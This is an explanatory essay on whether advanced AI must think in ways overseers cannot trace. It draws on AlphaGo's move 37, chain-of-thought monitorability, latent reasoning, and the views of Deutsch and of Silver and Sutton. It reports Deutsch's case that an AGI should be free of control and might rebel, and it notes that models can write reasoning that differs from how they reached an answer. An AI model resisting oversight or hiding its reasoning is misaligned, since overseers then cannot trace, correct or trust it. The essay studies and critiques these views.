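# Whether Advanced AI Needs to Think in Ways People Cannot Trace, and What That Means for Oversight

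## What it means for an idea to be traceable

One argument holds that an AI cleverer than the people who oversee it must sometimes have thoughts they could not have foreseen and cannot follow, because otherwise it could do nothing for them that they could not do themselves, given time. Some people conclude that requiring overseers to follow every step would remove whatever makes such a system valuable. Others accept the premise and conclude that nobody should build one. A third group denies that good reasoning has to be hard to read. The dispute is mostly about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at such tasks, but it already arises in practice with ordinary language models.

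The debate often conflates predicting a thought, following it, and knowing whether it is right. An idea or action is *predictable* if an overseer could say in advance what the system will think or do. It is *traceable* if an overseer can follow the steps that led to it, either as they happen or afterward. It is *checkable* if an overseer can establish that the result is correct or safe without following how the system found it.

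Something can be predictable, traceable or easy to check without being the other two. Few people can predict the answer to a long multiplication, but anyone with a pencil can trace the steps. A dog's owner can predict that it will bark at the postman without knowing what happens in its brain. A stranger's guess at the combination of a safe is easy to check by trying it, even if nobody knows how the stranger came up with it.

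### Move 37

The most common example in this debate is a move in Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", placing a stone diagonally against one of Lee's, but farther from the edge of the board than was customary.

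*How Google's AI Viewed the Move No Human Could Understand*, a Wired article by Cade Metz (2016), reports that one commentator called AlphaGo's move very strange and another thought it was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo and then advised its makers, called the move beautiful and said it was "not a human move". David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, was watching from the control room and had no more insight into the move than the spectators did.

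AlphaGo combined two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers. The policy network, which first learned from expert human games, proposed plausible moves. The value network predicted who would win from a given position. A search procedure then played out promising sequences of moves. After the game, Silver looked up the program's calculations and found that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in ten thousand.

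That figure measures how far the move lay from human habit, not how good it was. A human move can be just as improbable by AlphaGo's estimate. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's own account of the project, gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

In one sense, people could trace much of AlphaGo's move 37. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) used DeepMind's technical paper to infer how the program chose it. The search weighed the low probability that a human would play the move against the move's estimated value, so that value must have been very high. AlphaGo could not have learned to value such a move by imitating human games, so it must have learned this from the games it played against itself. Bailey also pointed out that chance affected several stages of both training and play. A second AlphaGo, trained the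 same way, might never have learned to value the move, and even the same program might not have sampled it.

All of this explains how the program selected the move, but it gives no reason that a Go player could use. Fan Hui said that after about ten seconds he saw how the stone connected with the eighteen black stones already on the board, so an expert could partly understand the move. David Wu, the main developer of the open-source Go program KataGo, is more pessimistic. In the online discussion *What Was So Great About Move 37*, Wu wrote that the variations after the move are fairly simple and that the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will prove useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. Wu doubts that anyone can put such a judgement into words in a practical way, and suspects that most explanations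 would only stop people asking. A log of the arithmetic and an explanation a person can follow are both called traces, but only the explanation lets an overseer trace an idea.

Go players have nonetheless used ideas they cannot trace. By 2017, professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's openings in tournaments, although no one fully understood how some of them led to victory, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017). The players were not yet winning consistently with the copied moves, perhaps because they did not know how to follow them up.

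A spectator who understands nothing about strategy can check who has won a game of Go, because the rules settle it. The match therefore established that AlphaGo could beat one of the best players alive. It did not establish whether move 37 deserves credit for the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026), the head of Google DeepMind, still calls the move decisive because the stone stood in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Wu reports that, according to stronger modern programs, the balance of the game barely changed around that move, Lee's answer was fine, and both players had other options about as good. A stone can turn out useful without having been the best choice, so Wu's evidence is better because it compares the move with its alternatives. Anyone can also repeat the analysis with free software.

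Even so, a strong program's evaluation of a move is not a proof. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that mathematicians have rigorously solved Go only on boards of about five lines by five, whereas the real game is played on nineteen by nineteen. Superhuman programs also have blind spots. KataGo can misjudge groups of stones that loop back on themselves, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, a site by the research group FAR AI, describes how the Go expert Kellin Pelrine learned a different trick, the "gift attack", and beat KataGo with it. A long record of wins shows that a program's judgement is good on the whole, but not that a particular move is right.

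One detail of the Go evidence supports the view that the value lies in untraceable thought, which is that the programs' lead is largest in long-term judgement, the part of the game that is hardest to put into words. Wu says top professionals can still occasionally out-calculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights, but nobody outplays them through better long-term judgement. In the interview *Go Lives*, Lantz gives the Go teacher Nate Morse's similar view of a 2026 match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player, had a two-stone head start and beat KataGo by two games to one. Morse thought Shin read out the variations better, while KataGo was far better at judging which outcome to prefer.

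### Turing on surprise and teaching

The idea is much older than AlphaGo. In 1842, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Turing (1950) replied to this objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine thought. He thought a better form of the objection was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency", largely because he did his own calculations in a hurry. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact knows all its consequences at once.

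This reply implies that a machine can surprise people simply because nobody has done the calculations, even if the machine isn't clever. Turing gave the example of a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. Turing had written the program and could have traced every step, but someone who saw only the outputs could not.

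Later in the paper, Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. More relevant to oversight, he said that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", yet could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Like the dog's owner, the teacher can predict some of the behaviour but can trace very little of what produces it.

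Turing added that intelligent behaviour "presumably" consists in a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, though a rather slight one that does not lead to randomness or pointless loops. He did not argue for this at any length. People who say that intelligence needs freedom can fairly claim him as a forerunner, as long as they acknowledge that he meant only a slight departure.

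### How a language model reaches an answer

Most of today's advanced AI systems are language models. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Training sets the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, and engineers don't write the resulting rules by hand.

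A model tends to answer questions better if it first writes out intermediate steps, as *MUX* (2026), a paper on faster forms of reasoning, notes in passing. This text is called the *chain of thought*. Asked how many minutes there are in a week, a model might write that seven days of 24 hours make 168 hours and that 168 times 60 is 10,080, then give its answer. The steps help the model as well as the reader, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

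To produce each token, a model passes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, through a stack of layers. In the ordinary design, the final result can re-enter the model as input only after it has been reduced to a single visible token, a constraint that Tyler (2026) sets out formally. The model can do some thinking inside the stack, but a long enough chain of dependent steps has to come out as text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much thinking can stay inside by "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step people can read.

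In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds a hidden state straight back in as its next input, without turning it into a word, and may do so many times before it writes an answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a study of how to detect misbehaviour in such models, notes that these hidden states have no inherent meaning as text, and that this makes latent reasoning both more efficient and a safety concern.

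A written chain of thought is not a guaranteed trace either. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) recounts a 2023 finding that models sometimes reach an answer in one way and write down another. Researchers therefore use the term *monitorability* for how well an observer can tell relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what can be observed of it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers rough measures of two parts of monitorability. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning that the answer needed. For example, a chain of thought that consisted only of "10,080" would be perfectly legible but would leave out almost all of that reasoning.

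*Oversight* is the means by which people watch, judge, correct and stop an AI system. Overseers read chains of thought and records of actions, test outputs, retrain a model that behaves badly, and withdraw its permissions or shut it down. The three properties help them at different stages. Someone who must approve a plan before it starts needs some ability to predict where it will lead. Someone monitoring the work as it happens needs a trace, and someone testing the result needs a way to check it. A system's *latitude* is the range of thoughts, proposals or actions that overseers allow without prior approval. Latitude can be wide in one respect and narrow in another, as with AlphaGo, which could consider any line of play but could act only by placing a stone.

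Overseers got readable reasoning partly by luck. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak (2025) recalled that ten years earlier researchers expected to judge AI agents by behaviour alone, without seeing their goals, beliefs or plans. Korbak was also a lead author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. The post introducing it says that models now write out their reasoning clearly enough to follow "most of the time". The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls this a powerful new tool for oversight and warns that it could be lost to technical and commercial pressures.

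### Three versions of the claim

People who say that advanced AI must think beyond our reach may mean any of three things, and each calls for different evidence.

Some people consider latitude in thinking part of the definition of general intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch has argued for a similar view in an essay on creativity and AI. On this view, a system confined to approved thoughts would not be a general intelligence, however well it was engineered. Hassabis comes close to this when he says that artificial general intelligence would need true creativity, enough to invent a game as deep as Go and not just a new move in one. But such an invention only has to be new, which means that people could not have predicted it. They might still be able to follow the steps that led to it afterwards.

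A more modest version holds that latitude to think in untraceable ways improves performance. A readable system might still be generally intelligent, only slower or weaker than it could have been, and the loss would need to be measured. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that a written token carries about 15 bits of information, while a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each carries 40,960, roughly 2,700 times as much. This difference shows why people expect a loss, but it is a difference in capacity, and a high-capacity channel can carry very little useful thought. If this version is right, traceability reduces performance, and people can decide whether to accept that loss.

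In the last version, superior intelligence makes an AI's thinking untraceable whether or not anyone wants it to be. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof of a similar claim, that no person can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, put the idea more loosely in a 2024 lecture, saying, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (quoted in Reuters, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

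The proof concerns only complete prediction. Yampolskiy allows that people may still predict better than chance, and may foresee an outcome without foreseeing the steps, as when a spectator expects a chess program to win but cannot name its next move. He also distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility. People can follow ideas they could not have predicted, as students do when they follow proofs they could never have found. To conclude that people cannot follow an idea because they could not have predicted it, a defender of this version must also assume that some good ideas have no explanation simple enough for a person to understand. If Wu is right about move 37, the move is a small example of such an idea, although the rules of Go let anyone see who won.

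## The view that general intelligence requires freedom of thought

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), David Deutsch makes the fullest case that freedom of thought is part of what general intelligence is. Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, takes his account of thinking from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that people form theories by guessing, which he called conjecture, and then look for faults in their guesses, rather than deriving theories from evidence. For example, a child who watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood has to guess what the groove is for before he or she can usefully copy the adult. Deutsch argues that statistical updating, which adjusts how strongly someone believes each hypothesis as evidence comes in, cannot replace guessing because it never produces a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

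Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations in this way. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a program that thinks, and Deutsch would call it a person. He says that chess engines, voice assistants and language models do not think in this sense. He likes language models and says they have roughly doubled his writing speed, but on Sana's podcast episode *David Deutsch* he called their direction of development "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He therefore demands freedom only for AGI, which he believes nobody yet knows how to write.

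### Why the space of ideas must be open

Laid out in steps, Deutsch's reasoning runs as follows:

1. New explanations arise only when a thinker guesses at them and criticises the guesses.
2. Nobody can say in advance which ideas a problem will turn out to need.
3. A thinker's objectives are ideas too, and the thinker creates and revises them during the search.
4. So no fixed, testable criterion can define what an AGI should produce from a given input.
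5. Designers who close off part of the space of ideas may be closing off the solution, or a better objective. For an AGI, therefore, "the whole space of ideas must be open".
6. So nobody can prove, from the program's starting state, what it will never think. The only way to find out is to run it.

Deutsch gave an example of unforeseeable ideas in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker recorded around the end of 2023 and published by Walker. If someone in 1900 had asked what knowledge would let people generate as much electricity as they wanted in 2000, nobody would have named the properties of the uranium atom. A machine built in 1900 without the ability to think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power, and Deutsch expects any such limit to eventually stop a system from making progress.

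The example is a good reason to be wary of putting topics off limits, but it doesn't show that every topic must stay open. A machine that could not think about forging its owner's signature might still have thought of uranium. Deutsch would answer that nobody knows which exclusions are harmless, and he points out that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and crossword-solving. His point supports a strong presumption against closing off ideas, but a designer could still decide that a particular exclusion was worth the risk.

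Deutsch uses chess to show how an AGI would differ from existing programs. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines of play likely to end in checkmate. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting continuation instead of the winning one, or invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program cannot consider these options because its designers left out that capacity, and Deutsch thinks this omission is what makes it good at chess. A program with a fixed goal can still produce surprises, as AlphaGo did with move 37 while searching only for a win, but AlphaGo could not question whether winning was worthwhile.

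The last step, about what nobody can prove, resembles the undecidability results of computer science, but Deutsch does not derive it from them. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he said that proving things about AGI is impossible without a theory of what an AGI is. By that standard his own claim is a conjecture. He would probably accept this, since he also said that such questions are matters for argument, not proof.

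### Rights and upbringing in place of control

Deutsch says AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and he expects some of them to be criminals. He proposes treating them the way societies at their best treat people. An AGI would have full human rights and own the computer it runs on. It could take a job, with the rights of an employee. He told Naval that voting rules would need some adjustment for minds that can copy themselves. Courts could fine an AGI that broke the law, which would reduce its access to hardware. If it made a backup copy to escape punishment, the law could treat this much as it treats a gangster who sends underlings to commit crimes and take the blame.

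Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child, and he has unusual views about children. He told Naval that education should be "coercion off, not interaction off", meaning that adults should offer things, warn and argue, but not aim at obedience. He again relies on Popper's account of learning, in which learners have to create knowledge by guessing, so training them to obey suppresses the ability they need to learn. He also thinks that enslaved or brainwashed people are entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some AGIs in that position would. The talk summary that Deutsch and Siskin published in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* equates shackling an AGI's thinking with slavery. In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch called a slave revolt the most plausible route to an AGI catastrophe.

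None of the six steps implies that a system must be free to *act* on its ideas. They would apply just as well to a mind that could think about anything but could only write. When Deutsch told Pinker that a creative system cannot be an obedient one, Pinker made a similar point: a system asked for a melody or a cure would not want to get up and walk around unless someone had programmed it to. Deutsch replied with the uranium example, which concerns what a system can think about, not what it may do. His remark about obedience seems to hold for a system's conclusions but not for its conduct. Nobody can usefully order a scientist to find that a drug works, but a hospital can order the same scientist not to give the drug to patients until a committee has approved the trial, without making the scientist's thinking any less free. The courts Deutsch describes would likewise punish AGIs for their actions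 but not for their thoughts.

Thought and action are not entirely separate, because some guesses can be criticised only by experiment. Deutsch and Pinker agreed that the need for experiments would slow down even a very fast mind. A system that is not allowed to act has to rely on whatever evidence people collect for it. But this limits its thinking only partly, and people could run the experiments.

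The stronger reason to let an AGI act freely is moral. If it is a person, then keeping it in a box without trial is imprisonment, even if it can think freely there. This reason depends entirely on AGIs being people, which Deutsch infers from his view that anything able to create explanations would also have an inner life. Pinker thinks nobody can know this, and would rather build AIs as tools. Someone who agrees with Pinker can accept the whole argument for open thought and still restrict what a system does and read its thoughts. Deutsch's argument implies that overseers cannot predict everything an AGI will think, but not that they cannot trace its thoughts as they occur. An AGI might object to this tracing as an invasion of privacy, but that objection also assumes it is a person.

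### Whether an open mind would have good goals

Pinker granted that a creative system might need unlimited knowledge, but asked, "why would it need no constraints on goals?" He was drawing on an idea that he traced to David Hume and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), named the *orthogonality thesis*. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here is skill at working out what is true and which actions lead to which results, and knowing these things does not determine what to want. A superintelligence could therefore understand human morality perfectly and still care only about making paper clips. The weak form of the thesis is only that such minds are possible. A stronger form is that they would also be no harder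 to build than minds with better goals.

Deutsch replied to Pinker that a creative system always faces conflicting goals. A system looking for sources of electricity in 1900 would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and the sun. To choose, it would need values, and it would have to be able to change them, or it would get stuck once it had tried everything its original values allowed. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch also says that forcing a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel" makes that person worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. Together, these remarks suggest a reply to Bostrom. A system creative enough to defeat humanity would also be creative enough to question its goal of making paper clips, and a system that could not question that goal would eventually meet a problem it could not solve.

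Deutsch has to show that a creative mind must be able to revise its *final* goals, and the electricity example in this reply does not show that. Steam and solar power are both means to electricity, so an engineer can switch between them as often as necessary without wanting electricity any less. In the same way, a paper-clip maker could think about uranium, or even about moral philosophy, and ask each time whether it would lead to more paper clips.

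He gave a better example in the Sana interview, where he said that gardeners have no fixed idea of what a garden is and work out what theirs should be while they are working on it. A detailed specification written in advance would produce a worse garden. But a hired gardener can discover what the garden should be while aiming throughout to please its owner, so the final goal can stay fixed while everything that serves it is open to revision.

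Even a mind that could revise its final goals might revise them for the worse, and Deutsch does not deny this. He told Pinker that bringing an AGI into society as a person is "the only way known" to stop it from becoming immoral, and that the method is not foolproof. In his view, then, freedom of thought makes a mind capable of learning good goals from a good culture, but whether it learns them depends on how well they are taught.

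Deutsch thinks it works very well with people. By his rough estimate, at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would mean about 80 such people in the world today. But his estimate covers only human children. Deutsch himself mentioned to Naval that babies are born with behaviours, such as smiling, that affect how adults treat them. They also grow up to be about as strong and as quick as everyone else. An AGI might have no such inborn behaviours and might think far faster than its parents. Deutsch replies that people could use the same hardware to speed up their own thinking. Until they can, his estimate is poor evidence about AGIs.

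The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, who shares much of Deutsch's outlook, has admitted to a similar gap. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate published by Shapira, he called the orthogonality thesis dishonest and misleading. He has also tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably converge on compassionate values even if it started out nasty, but said he had not "quite managed to yet".

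### Reward and the new mathematics

Deutsch's title refers to his claim that external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to an AGI if they dominated its decisions, as he thinks they are to creative thought in people. Developers now train language models partly in this way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and the training process makes whatever it did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward-trained systems found a great deal of new mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI released their solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems at once, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*.

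If "poison" means that reward-trained systems cannot discover anything important, these results refute the claim, at least for mathematics. They also count against Deutsch's inference that because objectives change, there is no fixed criterion. A developer can fix a criterion without knowing what will satisfy it. One such criterion is "a valid proof of this statement", which can be applied by a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

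Deutsch could reply that mathematics is a special case. The sociologist Harry Collins argues along these lines in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026). Collins accepts that computers make discoveries, including some that people could not make, in closed spaces where someone has supplied the rules or clean data. But he says science also requires belonging to a community that invents new language for problems nobody foresaw. This reply would be awkward for Deutsch, because he told Naval that people create knowledge in the same way in mathematics, physics and psychology. If a system can make good conjectures in mathematics, his theory gives no reason why it should fail to make them elsewhere.

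Deutsch could also deny that the systems conjecture at all. He accepts that biological evolution produced something as new as flight without thinking, by keeping the small blind changes that worked. Reward-trained systems might be a much faster process of the same kind. But he also says that evolution cannot leap across gaps as explanations can, so he would have to show that none of the new proofs needed such a leap.

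Deutsch's best reply would be that people chose the problems. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Some people who work on AI agree that choosing problems is still a human task. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity at a physics meeting covered by Physics World, said that asking questions was the essence of good physics and so far "100% our domain".

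This reply preserves Deutsch's definition of general intelligence but removes much of its practical importance. The uranium example was meant to show that a restricted system would fail to solve the problems people gave it. If the only objection to the mathematical systems is that someone else chose their problems, they may not be people, but they are extremely useful, because an overseer who wants a proof or a cure can choose the problem. Deutsch might still be right that the greatest advances come from asking a question nobody had thought to ask, and systems that only answer other people's questions would miss those advances. But there is no sharp boundary between choosing problems and solving them, because anyone who proves a hard theorem has to choose many smaller problems along the way.

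### Ideas that people could still understand

Deutsch nevertheless believes that humans could understand an AGI's ideas. In the 2019 essay he says that human brains can think anything an AGI can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and that technology can remove both limitations.

Deutsch gave the argument at greatest length in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel. He argued that a brain, like an ordinary computer, is universal, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run. If another mind has more of either, people can add the same hardware to their own. Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that humans cannot understand some concepts, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied that if understanding such a concept took special hardware, that hardware would itself be doing a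 computation, so an artificial device could do the same computation and send the results to a human brain.

In Deutsch's view, an AGI's ideas would be unpredictable, but people could eventually trace any of them. If he is right, Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence does not establish that people could not follow it. Deutsch's view therefore supports the claim that AGI must be free to think unforeseen thoughts, but not the claim that people would be unable to understand them.

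The argument is stronger on computation than on understanding. A person can follow a program's arithmetic without understanding its choice, as with move 37. Universality guarantees that people can do the arithmetic, but not that the arithmetic contains an explanation, or that anyone able to run the program could understand that explanation. Deutsch cannot prove either of these, because he has no theory of how minds create explanations, and he says that nobody else has one either. History gives him some support, since by his account people worked out quantum mechanics with much the same kind of brain that their ancestors had when they were making campfires.

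In another objection, Patel cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, which meant that they could not do things like total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, except for those with brain damage. He said they lacked knowledge, a culture and the desire to learn, all of which can change. His colleague Brett Hall, for example, would like to speak Mandarin and is capable of learning it, but will never want to enough to do the work. Patel thought that inborn differences explained the facts better and cited studies of identical twins who grew up apart and had very similar IQ scores. Deutsch answered that such studies cannot control for every way people treat similar-looking children alike.

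Even if Deutsch is right, overseers would still face practical problems. An explanation that takes ten years to learn would not help someone who must approve a plan within days, and the technology that is supposed to equalise speed and memory does not exist. Patel doubted that expanding a brain would be easy. An AGI also could not transfer its understanding directly, because on Popper's account the listener has to guess what the speaker means and may guess wrong. Deutsch remarked to Naval that physicists differ in what they understand by a basic mathematical term like "manifold". An AGI with the freedom that Deutsch wants for it could also decline to explain itself.

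### How people would recognise an AGI

If no fixed criterion can define an AGI, it is hard to see how anyone could test for one. In 2019 Deutsch thought that testing during development might be counterproductive or even immoral. He imagined a school where disobedience was a compulsory subject, with an exam that gave extra credit to pupils who skipped it. Like Turing, he supposed that we would recognise an AGI when we saw one.

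In the Sana interview on September 3, 2025, he said that the first sign of AGI would be a theory, not a machine's behaviour. Someone would publish a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it.

Three weeks later, Deutsch accepted a test based on what a machine had done. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates his exchange with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to September 24. Altman asked him to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, and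 said we know that people are general intelligences by "telling their story". He has continued to question the present approach, and on July 30, 2026, he led a discussion on the limitations of language models at the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

The two statements from September 2025 are compatible if people need a theory to build an AGI but could recognise one by its story. But the story would have to be true. A language model has been trained on many scientists' accounts of why they chose their problems and could easily write another, whether or not it matched what the model had done. Physicists could check the theory of quantum gravity without knowing where it came from, but they would have to trace the model's reasoning to find out whether it had really chosen the problem.

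## The view that the best methods of thought will not be human ones

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think that an AI that learns mainly from people will not get far beyond them. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that the next AI agents will learn mostly by acting and seeing what happens. They claim that the most capable systems will learn and reason in ways that nobody taught them. This is a claim about performance; unlike Deutsch, Silver and Sutton do not say what a mind must be like to count as a general intelligence.

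### The ceiling on human data

Silver and Sutton think part of the problem is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, and that this data doesn't include theorems nobody has discovered.

The other part is judgement, because developers often reward a model for answers that human experts prefer. An expert who rates a proposed experiment before anyone runs it may mark down a good idea, and the model then learns to avoid such ideas. A rater who shared the commentators' first opinion of move 37 would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which come from the results of an action. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who ate the cake rather than an expert who only read the recipe.

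Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

This is a good argument against making human approval the only source of reward, but it does not show that a system's reasoning has to be hard to follow. An overseer can base the reward on results and still read how the system reached them.

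Silver now wants to do without human data altogether. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he left to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, say the system will have no pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided a shortcut, and predicts that attempts to reach superintelligence through language models will fail.

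The company had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026, before it had an established product (Exame, *Quem é David Silver*, 2026). In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). In September it hired six experienced people as "cofounders", some from Google DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sutton has cofounded a company with similar aims, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he wants agents that never stop learning because the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating.

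The new mathematics of 2026 supports the 2025 essay better than it supports Silver's current position. The essay says only that imitating people is not enough by itself, and systems that practised against checkable results went beyond what people knew. But many of those systems were language models, which had first learned from human text. Silver's best evidence for starting from nothing is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself and found strategies that human players have since adopted. The rules of those games provide a perfect reward, though, and the essay itself says that agents of this kind never moved from simulations to the messier problems of the real world.

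### Language as a medium for thought

A language model with a long enough chain of thought can in principle carry out any computation in words. Silver and Sutton accept this, but think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium. They expect more efficient ones to exist, perhaps using symbols or continuous numbers, and think a system could discover them by learning how to think from experience.

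The essay says little about why. One natural reason is that language developed for people to talk to one another, and it would be a coincidence if it were also the best medium for a machine's private calculations. Researchers would need experiments to measure how much the alternatives improve performance. But a better medium than English could still be readable. Mathematicians invented algebraic notation because ordinary sentences were too clumsy, and other people learned it. AlphaProof, which Silver and Sutton say proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, produces formal proofs that an expert can read line by line, even if the network's reasons for trying each line stay hidden.

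Silver and Sutton also argue from history that an agent trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. With training data from 1,000 years ago it might have appealed to God, and with data from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. To get past any of these explanations, it would have needed to make hypotheses and test them against the world. This is a strong argument for experiments but a weak one for inhuman thought, because people made all of these changes themselves and students can follow them.

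Silver has described a clearer case of a method that people did not devise. The newsletter post *deepmind built an ai that invents* reports him confirming that DeepMind built a system that discovered its own reinforcement learning algorithms, which outperformed human-designed ones. People could verify the improvement by comparing how well agents learned with each algorithm, even without understanding why the new ones worked.

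### Search without a fixed destination

Silver and Sutton's agents still pursue a goal that someone has given them. Researchers on *open-ended search* relax this requirement too. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast it with directed search, in which a designer defines a score and a program tries to raise it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions in which many different things can arise and lets the process build on them. The approach is modeled on biological evolution. In an early system called Tierra, programs that copied themselves competed in a shared computer memory. Parasitic programs evolved without anyone planning them, followed by other programs that exploited the parasites.

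The case for searching this way is that the steps towards a great discovery often don't look like the discovery, so a program that keeps only what resembles its goal will throw them away. Some evidence comes from POET, a system that trains a population of simulated agents on gradually changing obstacle courses and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. Some agents mastered courses that were too hard for agents trained on them directly.

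POET needed freedom to choose the obstacle courses its agents practised on, but its history is fairly easy to follow. Each change to a course is small, so the earlier courses are a good guide to the current one.

### Novel but learnable

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a formal definition. It calls a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing artifacts, such as game strategies, scientific papers or designs, that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

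Suppose an observer has seen the first *t* artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number *T*. Let L(*t*, *T*) be the expected loss, meaning how wrong the prediction is on average. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T′* such that L(*t*, *T′*) > L(*t*, *T*). Without further study, the observer will always come to something harder to predict.
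- **Learnability:** for every *T*, and for all *t* < *t′* < *T*, L(*t′*, *T*) < L(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the earlier artifacts always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

For example, imagine an engineering student who studies a system that keeps designing new aircraft. The losses, which are invented for illustration, might look like this:

| Designs studied | Loss on design 4 | Loss on design 5 | Loss on design 6 |
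|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 42 | 55 |
| 2 | 22 | 35 | 47 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 | 38 |

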